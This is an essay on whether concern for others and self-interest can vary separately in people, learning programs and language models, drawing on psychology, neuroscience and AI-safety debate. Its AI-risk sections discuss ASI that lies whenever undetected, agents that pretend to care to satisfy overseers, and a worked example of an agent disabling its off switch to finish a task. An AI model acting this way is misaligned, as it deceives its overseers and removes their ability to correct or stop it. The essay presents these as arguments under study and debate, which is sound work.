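# Whether concern for others and self-interest are bundled or separable in learned agents

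## What "bundled" and "separable" mean, and how to test for them

People and animals differ in how much they care what happens to others and in how hard they pursue their own ends. Computer programs that learn also differ in these ways, at least in their behavior. A learned agent is any person, animal or program whose choices have been shaped by experience or training. Such an agent has a prosocial disposition if it tends, across situations, to give weight to the interests of others, and a self-interested disposition if it tends to give weight to its own payoff. Most agents have some of each. The two dispositions are bundled if they vary together or if changing one changes the other. They are separable if one can change while the other stays roughly the same.

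Clinical psychologists face this question with patients who seem to lack concern for others but look after themselves well. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face it because they train for competence, or how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. It is far from obvious whether concern for others comes with competence or has to be added separately. If the dispositions are bundled, curbing an agent's selfishness may make it care less about everyone. An agent whose dispositions are separable can become very good at getting what it wants without caring about anyone else at all.

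### Three questions that sound like one

The question of whether concern and self-interest "go together" may be about correlation across individuals, meaning whether people with more of one also have more of the other. It may be about intervention, meaning whether a drug, an injury or an edit to a program that changes one disposition in a particular agent also changes the other. Or it may be about training, meaning whether an agent that learns under pressure to serve itself well becomes concerned for others as a by-product.

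Height and weight can look bundled or separable depending on the test. They correlate across adults, but feeding an adult more changes only weight. Feeding an undernourished child more changes both.

*Differential Reward Learning for Self and Others Predicts Self-Reported Altruism* (Kwak, Pearson and Huettel, 2014) reports a correlational test. In the experiment, 102 people each drew a hundred cards from four decks, and every card won or lost money for both the player and a children's charity. One deck was good for both, one was bad for both, and the other two favoured one party at the other's expense. Players who learned to pick the decks that paid the charity scored higher on an altruism questionnaire (a correlation of 0.33), while learning to pick the decks that paid oneself was unrelated to those scores (−0.012). These figures exclude 36 players who showed no learning, and including them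 lowers the charity correlation to 0.21. The experiment didn't alter anyone's altruism or upbringing, so it has no bearing on intervention or training.

### What a dissociation can establish

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through brain injury, have the best-developed vocabulary for interventions. When damage ruins one ability and spares another, they call it a single dissociation. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, explain why this is weak evidence that the abilities are separable. Many people can walk but not run, yet both abilities use the same legs and lungs. Running puts more demand on them, so a general weakness affects it first. A double dissociation also requires the opposite case, in which damage spares the first ability and ruins the second. For example, a broken leg stops running but not throwing, and a broken arm stops throwing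 but not running. General weakness alone can't produce both results.

Even a double dissociation can mislead. In another of Chater and Ganis's examples, a blister in one spot on the hand prevents someone from throwing a javelin but allows rope climbing, and a blister slightly to the side does the reverse, although both activities use the same hand and arm. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar when they trained a small network on a rule with some exceptions and then damaged it. Removing one internal unit produced errors on 50% of the exceptions and under 1% of the regular cases; cutting a certain connection produced errors on 41.5% of the regular cases and none of the exceptions. Yet the network had no separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. The dissociations were rather weak and depended on a few units that happened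 to matter a great deal, which is less likely in a large network.

This objection has less force against separability as defined above than against a theory of the brain. The blister does stop the throwing and leave the climbing unaffected. That kind of result is enough to tell us whether an agent can lose concern for others and keep its self-interest, even if we don't know the internal structure that produces it.

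A stricter pattern occurs when a single manipulation raises one measure and lowers the other. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, point out that this pattern rules out the possibility that both measures rise and fall with one underlying quantity, and that the experimenter doesn't have to prove that anything stayed exactly at zero. Suppose a drug made people more generous and less keen to earn for themselves. It could not be working only through drive, meaning how hard an agent will work for a reward. But concern might still be rising only because self-interest is falling, which is a form of bundling. To show that the dispositions are separable, an experimenter still has to find a case where one changes and the other doesn't.

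### Two weights, and why sharing games miss one of them

Economists usually measure concern for others with games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses another, in which two parties fish the same lake and each decides how much to take. The stock collapses if together they take too much. Social dilemmas are harder to interpret than the Dictator Game, because a player may hold back out of concern or may defect only because they expect the other to.

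A simple formula covers what these games try to measure. Let an agent value an outcome as

U = w_self × own reward + w_other × other's reward.

Here w_self is the strength of the self-interested disposition and w_other the strength of the prosocial one. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), a linear formula of this kind describes most of the social orientations in the literature. The formula is crude, because it implies that an agent that puts less weight on the other player than on itself will keep all the money in the Dictator Game, where many people share. Some models therefore add a preference for fairness, but the linear formula is sufficient here.

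Suppose agent A puts a weight of 1 on its own reward (w_self) and 0.5 on the other player's (w_other), while agent B uses weights of 2 and 1. Each can give up 4 units of reward so that the other player gets 10. The trade is worth −4 + 5 = 1 to A and −8 + 10 = 2 to B, so both accept. If they have to give up 6 instead, it is worth −1 to A and −2 to B, so both refuse. A and B make the same choice on every offer of this kind, because an agent accepts when w_self × (change in own reward) + w_other × (change in other's reward) is above zero. Dividing by w_self shows that only the ratio w_other / w_self affects the choice, and that ratio is 0.5 for both agents. Their choices therefore can't reveal that B gives both rewards twice as much weight as A does.

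A task that requires effort can distinguish A from B, because their weights multiply rewards but not effort. Suppose a task earns a reward of 10, and the effort subtracts 8 from whatever value the agent places on that reward. A values the reward at 10 when it goes to A and at 5 when it goes to the other player, so A works only when it receives the reward itself. B values the reward at 20 and 10, so it works in both cases.

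| Agent | w_self | w_other | Most it will give up so the other gets 10 | Works for itself? | Works for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | yes | no |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | no | no |
| D | 1 | 1 | 10 | yes | yes |

C and D look equally generous in a sharing game, and more generous than A. D shares more than A because it cares more about the other player, while C shares more because it cares less about itself. C will not make an effort for anyone, so an effort task can be used to distinguish strong concern from weak self-interest when a sharing game cannot.

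Many standard measures have this limitation. Social value orientation, the index psychologists usually use, expresses the balance between self and other as an angle. In the version that *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes, 0° is a pure individualist and 45° gives both parties equal weight. A and B both score about 27°. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) applies the same index to learning programs, and the angle again ignores how large the rewards are overall. Kwak and colleagues also fitted their players' choices with a single number running from all-charity to all-self, a scale on which more concern for others necessarily means less self-interest.

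Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, make the same complaint about economic games. The cost to oneself and the benefit to the other are both money, so a change in generosity may only reflect a change in how someone values rewards in general. They prefer an effort task, which Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, had run on healthy adults. On each trial, a participant either rests for one credit or squeezes a handle at 30 to 70% of their maximum grip for two to ten credits. The credits go to the participant on half the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half. People accepted 79% of the offers to work for themselves and 54% of the offers to work for the stranger.

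The model that best fitted those choices multiplies the squared effort by a discount and subtracts the result from the reward. It uses one discount for oneself (median 0.07) and another for the stranger (median 0.15). Each discount is the cost of effort divided by the relevant weight, so the medians imply that w_other is a little under half of w_self, which is close to the ratio for A and B.

Effort tasks can't distinguish someone who cares twice as much from someone who finds effort half as unpleasant, because both will make the same choices. Scaling the required force to each person's grip strength reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

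Testing with a single offer can also mislead. Suppose an injury halved both of B's weights, making B identical to A. On the offer above, B would still work for itself but would stop working for the other player, which looks like a selective loss of concern. This is the same problem as in the example of the walkers and runners, and testing a wider range of offers solves it. At a cost of 12, the uninjured B still works for itself but A does not, which shows that the injury would reduce B's self-interest too.

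Lockwood and colleagues had such a range when they gave the task to 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Compared with healthy people and with patients injured elsewhere, these patients accepted fewer offers to work for the stranger but about as many to work for themselves. If both weights had fallen equally, the patients should also have accepted fewer offers to work for themselves. This is decent evidence that injury can lower concern for others without lowering self-interest, though the patients also responded less to differences in effort, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. It is also only a single dissociation. Damage further to the side of the region was associated with relatively more prosocial choices, but the measure was the stranger's rewards relative to the patient's own, so either less self-interest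 or more concern could explain the result.

### Empathy and warmth are different things again

An empathy test is not a reliable measure of w_other. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels or thinks, and affective empathy is sharing, or being moved by, what they feel. Cognitive empathy does not imply concern for others, since a competent swindler needs a good deal of it. Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin (2017), in *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, review evidence of a double dissociation between the two kinds, with affective empathy weak and cognitive empathy intact in psychopathy and the reverse in autism. They also distinguish the ability to empathise from the motive to do so.

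Willingness to empathise may not track willingness to help. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) had 13 patients with damage to the same region choose, for each picture, between sharing a refugee child's feelings and just describing the photograph. The patients chose to share the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy people. The group was small and did not include the patients who took the grip test, but the result is a reason not to treat willingness to empathise as a measure of how hard someone will work for a stranger.

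Warmth, a friendly and caring manner of expression, is even further from concern for others, but the two are easy to confuse in language models because expression is all they produce. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism and then make forced choices between a selfish and a generous option. The self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the scale, while the models picked the generous option 65.6% of the time. Andric treats the difference as overconfidence, which is debatable, since a rating on a seven-point scale is not a forecast of how often one will be generous. The correlation between the two measures is more relevant. It was 0.36, but with only 24 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to quite strong. The models were also advising a friend, so even within the scenario, the money they gave away was not their own.

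### Where each kind of agent gets its weights

Humans have innate drives, and experience builds on them. Batchelder and colleagues cite the argument that even the motive to empathise rests on innate mechanisms and does not have to be taught. Researchers can only infer a person's weights from behaviour.

A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error, and a programmer writes its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so determines which behaviour the learning reinforces. If the rule counts only the agent's own points, the agent may still learn to help where helping pays, but it gets no reward for another agent's gain in itself. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to add a term that depends on how the other agents are doing. The two-weight formula, which psychologists use as a model, is then written directly into the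 program's code. This makes such programs very well suited to studying training, but concern for others that the designer wrote into the reward is no evidence that such concern arises without being built in.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, including both condolence letters and fraudulent emails. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples until it behaves like an assistant. They don't specify a value for w_self or w_other at either stage.

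It is also unclear what would count as effort for such a system. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) makes a start on this question, though the models tested are now rather old. The models rated their motivation to do various tasks, and when choosing between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Telling them that a task was futile made them avoid it, and telling them it was meaningless made their answers shorter and worse. An effort test of concern would also need to vary who benefits from the work.

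Researchers have full access to a language model's internal activity, which they don't have with a brain. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that makes it active, and can then turn it up or down and see what changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also borrows from clinical research by disabling parts of a model, much as a stroke disables part of a brain, and combines this with activation steering.

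Activation steering changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activity as the model runs. The recipe has two lines:

steering vector = mean activity under one trait − mean activity under its opposite

new activity = old activity + β × steering vector

Sun and Zhang gave Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, 50 moral dilemmas, first with instructions to be altruistic and then with instructions not to be. They averaged the difference in activity at each layer, then added that difference, multiplied by a coefficient β, at the twentieth of the model's 28 layers. A positive β pushes the model towards altruism and a negative one pushes it away, but extreme values make it incoherent. They scored the model's words and choices separately because the two can differ. For example, a model steered towards forgiveness can sound more forgiving but send less money.

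Building the vector by subtracting selfish from generous treats the two dispositions as opposite ends of one axis. If one then rises as the other falls, the cause may be how the vector was built rather than the model. Sun and Zhang themselves suspect that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions. A fairer test would use separate vectors for concern and self-interest, each built against a neutral baseline, and measure both dispositions whenever either vector is applied.

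## Arguments about whether capable agents care about others by default

Developers do not choose a language model's w_self and w_other, which are whatever training happens to produce. The same may be true of much more capable future systems. What would such a system be like "by default", that is, if its developers took no special steps to make it care about anyone?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefited from doing so, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. In the two-weight formula, its w_other would be zero. Byrnes agrees that neither today's language models nor most people are like this, so he has to explain why they are a poor guide to ASI.

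### Byrnes's argument: search and imitation

If an AI runs an innovative company for years without human help, or founds a new science, something must explain how it finds the right actions, since random ones would practically never achieve this. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One argument that capable agents won't care about others by default is based on how they choose actions. The AI has goals about how the future turns out, and it searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, and it is how reinforcement learning and planning programs work, looking for whatever scores highest by any means available. A goal such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a goal of making the human's happiness as likely as possible, which forcibly drugging the human would achieve. A penalty for lying likewise becomes a reason not to get caught.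 Byrnes appeals to the experience of people who built such programs in the 2010s and found them ruthless unless someone went out of their way to prevent it.

The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a model to predict what a skilled person would do, and the model then does it. Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

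Byrnes argues that imitation alone would not match what people can do. With the same brain design that humans had in Pleistocene Africa, people invented science and industry from scratch, going far beyond anything they could have copied. As a test, he proposes sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they make comparable progress. He thinks current models would fail. Any system that passed would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, because its errors would pile up if it kept whatever seemed right. Byrnes thinks it would have to judge ideas by whether they help to achieve some goal, which is again search. He therefore expects that either a different kind of AI will overtake language models or developers will build powerful search into them, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases.

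The weakest part of this argument is the claim about how far imitation can go. In September 2026, Axios reported in *AI is changing math* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had resolved or substantially advanced problems that had been open for decades, and that a research version of Anthropic's Claude had made major progress on the Riemann hypothesis. These results are much more than a small step past the training data, though they fall short of centuries of unaided progress. It is also unclear whether they came from imitation or from the reinforcement learning that developers add afterwards. *Creative math research by AI as the latest sign of the end* includes the argument that they came from imitation, because research mathematics has no equivalent of endless practice games of chess, so reinforcement learning can only make a model better at drawing on ideas it already had.

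### Why most people are not ruthless

People also search for ways to achieve their goals, so Byrnes has to explain human kindness, which he does in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He describes the brain as learning by reinforcement, with a reward function that contains dozens of innate terms. Some penalize pain or reward eating when hungry, and others are social. He associates one social term, which he calls Sympathy Reward, with compassion. Another, Approval Reward, matters most for his argument.

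Approval Reward is strongest when a person is with someone else and they are paying attention to each other. The person finds it rewarding when the other seems to feel good and unpleasant when the other seems to feel bad. The effect then spreads to situations where the other is absent and the person only imagines what the other would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and how they stick to long plans. Someone saving for a car, for example, gets some of the reward straight away by feeling proud of saving.

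Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, so a plan to cheat can feel bad before anyone finds out. An ordinary reward signal would not have this effect. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be seen following them, because the reward depends only on what the programmer sees.

Byrnes hypothesizes that these rewards come from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and he calls his account a sketch. To support the claim that people care about others for their own sake, he relies on a thought experiment in which an elderly woman is alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard and nobody will ever know what she does. He expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort the daughter. A commenter replied that parental instincts are a special case and that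 many grown children decline to look after their parents. That seems fair, but it only limits how widely people care.

If Byrnes is right, concern for others and self-interest are partly bundled in people, because Approval Reward is also a source of status-seeking, credit-seeking and avoidance of blame. The two would be separable in AI, because a reward function contains only what a programmer puts in it. He says nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward into one.

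### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that almost any final goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence, by which he meant skill at achieving goals. Stuart Armstrong, who restated this "orthogonality thesis" in 2013, asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, trace the reasoning behind the thesis to the gap between "is" and "ought". An agent cannot work out what to want from facts about the world alone, so it can get better at predicting and planning without acquiring a new goal.

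Some philosophers disagree. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and several modern writers argue that anyone who really grasps a moral reason is motivated by it. If so, a more intelligent agent would discover more about morality and act on it. But this argument requires that moral truths exist and that knowing them motivates every rational agent. The second requirement looks doubtful if some intelligent people understand moral rules perfectly well and don't care about them.

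The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones a given kind of training is likely to produce. Myers and Everett point out that it is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral conduct in every AI system now in use. They attribute most of that correlation to deliberate safety training.

The argument from instrumental convergence goes further by predicting how agents will behave. Resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. An agent that plans well enough should therefore protect itself and gather resources even if nobody gave it a selfish drive.

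An agent can resist being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose it values finishing a task at 10 and values nothing else. Someone will switch it off before it finishes with probability q, unless it disables the switch, which lowers its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − q) if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever q is above 10%.

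The task could be curing patients, so an agent with a w_self of zero and a high w_other might act the same way. Suppose the agent also counts the harm to the people who lose control of it, and puts that harm at 4. Disabling the switch is now worth 5, and the agent does it only if q is above 50%. Concern for those people makes the agent more reluctant to disable the switch but doesn't rule it out.

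Self-interest is hard to measure because an agent that resists shutdown or hoards points may want survival or points only as a means to another goal. One way to check is to offer the agent points that cannot help with that goal. If it still works for them, the case for a self-interested disposition is stronger.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry says in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of the same essay, he points to chess computers, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program does not represent the fact that it is a program or that anyone could switch it off, so it could not plan to prevent this however well it played. The better objection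 is that instrumental convergence assumes an agent with a lasting goal that it pursues across many situations, and a capable AI might not have one.

### Could concern survive in a capable agent?

Some of the best objections to Byrnes appear in the comments under his post. One is that a search program maximises a score of its own internal picture of the world, because it cannot score the world directly. That score can depend on a learned concept such as loyalty or promise-keeping, so the program could search very hard for good plans and still reject one because it breaks a promise.

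The commenter who raised this also noted that a long enough search may find plans that are prudent according to the program's internal model but reckless in fact. But the same weakness would make a program bad at ordinary tasks, since it would keep choosing plans that fail in practice. Developers have to fix it anyway, and the fix might also protect the social concepts. This is plausible for errors about the world, but it does less to address Byrnes's worry about lying. If training scores an honest answer and an undetected lie equally, it doesn't favor honesty over concealment.

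Victor Levoso, another commenter, suggested that a language model might keep human-like goals when developers train it further. The model would start by imitating people, including their goals, and then get better at pursuing those goals. Levoso was arguing the optimists' side but expects developers to make such systems ruthless by accident.

Byrnes answers that continued learning would dilute the influence of the human text a model started with until it hardly mattered. A model that goes on learning for centuries has to keep changing its weights, and in the end nearly all of its training will have come from whatever standard it uses to select new ideas. He develops the point in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), arguing that if a language model did keep learning on its own, the learning would come from the code that chooses the new training data, not from imitation.

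Another commenter proposed continuing character training, meaning training on examples of good conduct, throughout the process so that its share of the total never falls towards zero. The commenter added that the model could check new lessons against the values it already has, as people often do. This seems a good reply to the dilution argument, which assumes that only one kind of training continues. The commenter put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" at over 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence. Whether character training would produce concern or just the appearance of it is a separate problem.

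The people who wrote the training text look after themselves as well as others, so an agent that imitates them faithfully should acquire both dispositions, along with any links between them.

### When cooperation pays

Agents may not need concern for others to behave well. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players earn 3 a round if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperating earns an expected total of 3 / (1 − δ), and defecting now earns 5 + δ / (1 − δ). A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore does at least as well by cooperating whenever δ is 0.5 or more.

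Neither player needs to care about the other to cooperate in such a game, so cooperation is poor evidence of a prosocial disposition. A player that puts no weight on the other's payoff (w_other = 0) will defect once it knows the current round is the last.

A stronger version of the argument depends on how well people read each other. One commenter wrote that pretending to care about friends while secretly exploiting them would fail badly, because others would notice and keeping up two stories is hard. The easiest way to seem like a good ally may be to become one. Developers can watch an AI more closely than friends watch each other, by examining its internal activity and testing it in many invented situations. Another commenter expected cooperative agents to recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them.

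Byrnes replies that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, so it will be honest for as long as honesty benefits it. He thinks most people find lying emotionally draining rather than mentally difficult, which would not deter an agent without those emotions. He also denies that human evolution is a good precedent, because evolution selected people's reward functions over many generations, whereas programmers normally write an AI's reward function themselves.

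I doubt argument can settle whether capable agents care about others by default, because the answer depends heavily on how well overseers can detect agents that only pretend to care.

 

### Does selfishness come from natural selection?

Some people expect AI to be selfish for the same reason that animals are. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already evolving by natural selection. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some leave more successors than others, and that successors inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argued that AI meets these conditions because systems differ, companies keep the successful ones, and new models build on old ones. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, so he expects it to favour selfish AI too.

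Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept the three conditions but reject the conclusion. They point out that dog breeding also meets the conditions but has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders decide which animals reproduce. They argue that selection favours selfishness when it is blind, meaning nobody chooses the survivors. AI development looks much more like breeding, since people decide which models to keep and mostly want helpful ones. This doesn't guarantee safety, because some breeders want aggressive dogs and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous.

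Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, in a reply that Boudry discusses, object that farmers select animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape. The dispute therefore depends on instrumental convergence, which he and Friederich left out of their paper. Boudry and Friederich's case against Hendrycks is persuasive, but it rules out only one way an AI could come to act selfishly. It also gives no reason to expect concern for others unless breeders select for it, since an AI with no survival instinct could have a low w_self and a w_other of zero.

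### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Most people seem to think intelligence and morality are linked. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. Participants read about an AI or, in some studies, a man. In one design, a breakthrough suddenly made the AI or the man far more intelligent, and participants rated them before and after it.

People might reasonably expect a cleverer machine to understand moral rules better without expecting it to care more about others. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence (understanding rules and predicting harm) and moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). Ratings of competence rose more with intelligence, but ratings of motivation also rose, by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56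 for Tom. When another group rated the expected change directly, the increases in motivation were almost the same, at 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom.

One of Byrnes's commenters guessed that most people would think smarter humans are more ruthless. These participants expected the opposite, although the group that rated the change directly also expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more dangerous. Some may have assumed that engineers who could make an AI that intelligent would also make it safe. The results are evidence about public expectations, not about how AI behaves.

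### What the arguments predict

Byrnes's account of kindness can be tested on people. If specific innate rewards produce concern, some people should have weak versions of them and still plan well and pursue their own interests. Concern should also appear early in childhood, before much teaching. If moral knowledge is enough to motivate any rational person, there should be no intelligent adults who understand morality but don't care about it.

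For AI, the arguments lead to different expectations about training and about what would count against them.

| Argument | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Competence without concern is possible | Proof that no such agent can exist; a correlation is not enough |
| Instrumental convergence | Capable planners protect themselves when it helps their goals | Planners that have lasting goals and understand shutdown, but never resist it |
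| Byrnes on search | Agents trained only on their own reward help others only when it pays | Costly, unrewarded help from such agents |
| Human goals survive further training | Language models keep both concern and self-interest as they improve | Concern fades as reinforcement learning increases |
| Repeated cooperation | Agents cooperate while they expect to meet again | Cooperation that continues in a known last round, which would suggest concern |
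| Selection by developers | Models acquire the traits that developers select for | Selfishness that grows over generations despite selection against it |

Experiments with reinforcement learning agents bear most directly on Byrnes's claim about search, while those with language models bear on whether concern survives further training. Good behavior by the newest language models would not refute Byrnes, because he already expects imitation to make them fairly decent. He says he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped imitation, trained a model by reinforcement learning from a random start and got a non-psychopathic result. He would "probably" be confused if a model stayed non-psychopathic after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

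## Evidence from adults with psychopathic traits

If concern for others and self-interest are separable in people, we would expect to find some adults who look after themselves well but care very little about anyone else. People with strong psychopathic traits are the obvious candidates. They are callous, emotionally shallow, manipulative and impulsive, and are popularly imagined as knowing exactly what others feel and using it against them. Such people would also be a problem for the view that understanding morality is enough to motivate any rational person. Research supports much of this picture, but there is far more evidence about their lack of concern than about whether their self-interest is intact.

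### How psychologists measure psychopathic traits

The standard clinical measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An interviewer scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, which cover interpersonal style (superficial charm, lying), emotion (shallow feelings, no remorse), lifestyle (impulsiveness, irresponsibility) and antisocial conduct. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem et al., 2021) gives the American threshold for a diagnosis as 30 points out of 40. About 15–25% of prisoners and 1% of the general population reach it.

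The total score can hide the emotional traits, which matter most here. Only four items measure them, worth 8 points altogether, so someone could score zero on all four and still reach 30, though that would be very unusual. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, warn that the checklist can classify someone as a psychopath mostly because of a long history of crime and drug use, even if their emotional traits are fairly mild.

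A newer approach, the triarchic model, leaves out criminal behaviour and divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) describes bold people as confident, socially assertive and calm under pressure. Mean people have little empathy and few close attachments, and they exploit others or treat them cruelly. Disinhibited people are impulsive, hostile and bad at planning. A 58-item questionnaire gives a score for each trait, which makes it possible to study people who have never been in prison.

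Of the three traits, meanness is the closest to a low w_other, the weight a person puts on other people's rewards. None of the three measures w_self, the weight a person puts on their own rewards. Boldness may help people get what they want and disinhibition often stops them from getting it, but neither measures how much they want it.

### Two kinds of empathy

Two meta-analyses found that people with psychopathy have deficits in both affective and cognitive empathy. This conflicts with the common account, in which psychopathy impairs affective empathy and leaves cognitive empathy intact. That account would explain how someone can charm and manipulate people without feeling anything for them.

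Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles covering 15,016 adults. They included only studies that used one of two questionnaires. The empathy questionnaire asks people how they usually react to others. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with empathic concern, which is close to affective empathy, and at −0.22 with perspective taking, a form of cognitive empathy. Squaring these modest correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for about 8% of the variation in empathic concern and 5% in perspective taking.

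Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis was much larger, with 477 records and 142,692 people, and included other kinds of empathy test. In it, groups high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than comparison groups on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a high-psychopathy group has less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group, and less cognitive empathy than about 59%. The common account is therefore right that affective empathy is more impaired, but wrong that cognitive empathy is intact.

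The three parts of the triarchic model relate quite differently to empathy. The correlations below are from Burghart and Mier, who had six samples for each.

| Trait | Empathic concern | Perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Meanness | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Disinhibition | −0.17 | −0.30 |

The strong figures for meanness are partly circular, because the model's definition of meanness includes a lack of empathy. The results for boldness are more interesting. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, surveyed 515 adults and found that bolder people reported better cognitive empathy and weaker affective empathy. This combination fits the profile of a charming manipulator, but boldness is only one component of psychopathy. The pattern may also be an artifact of self-report, since confident people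 are likely to rate themselves as good at reading others whether or not they are.

Self-ratings are a problem throughout this literature. In the few studies where an interviewer rated psychopathy with the checklist, Burghart and Mier found correlations with self-reported empathy close to zero, though with wide margins of error. Burghart and colleagues gave questionnaires to 50 patients in a forensic hospital and 315 people outside it. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the patients reported more psychopathic traits but no less empathy. Their answers to the items on empathic concern were so inconsistent with one another that the score is hard to interpret.

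Tests of performance avoid this problem. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what someone else was thinking or feeling. People with more psychopathic traits did worse, with no clear difference between tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings. Chang and colleagues think the difficulty is narrower, and that adults with psychopathy understand other people's thoughts normally and can answer simple questions about feelings, but have trouble when the emotional situation is complicated. They also think these adults tend not to consider another person's perspective unless a task requires it.

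The disagreement about cognitive empathy matters little to whether concern and self-interest are separable. Someone who has slight difficulty reading people can still manipulate them skillfully, and that difficulty would be a strange explanation for not caring about them at all.

### Unable or unwilling

In most brain imaging studies of empathy in psychopathy, participants have only watched other people. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) points out that a weak response under these conditions has at least two explanations. The viewer may be unable to respond normally, or may not be paying attention to the other person's feelings.

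In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group while they watched short film clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way (TherapyToronto, *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*). When told to watch the clips as they would a favourite film, the offenders showed weaker activity than the comparison group in brain regions that people also use for their own actions, sensations and emotions. When the researchers then asked everyone to empathise with the people on screen, the differences between the groups almost entirely disappeared (Medical Xpress, 2013).

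*Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, a later paper by two members of the team, Keysers and Gazzola, argues that researchers should distinguish the ability to empathise from the tendency to do so. On this view, psychopathy mostly affects the tendency, which may reflect a weak motive to empathise. A smaller experiment that Burghart and Mier describe is consistent with this. When researchers asked 22 people on parole to increase their concern for people in pain, brain regions associated with affective empathy became more active, including in parolees with high psychopathy scores.

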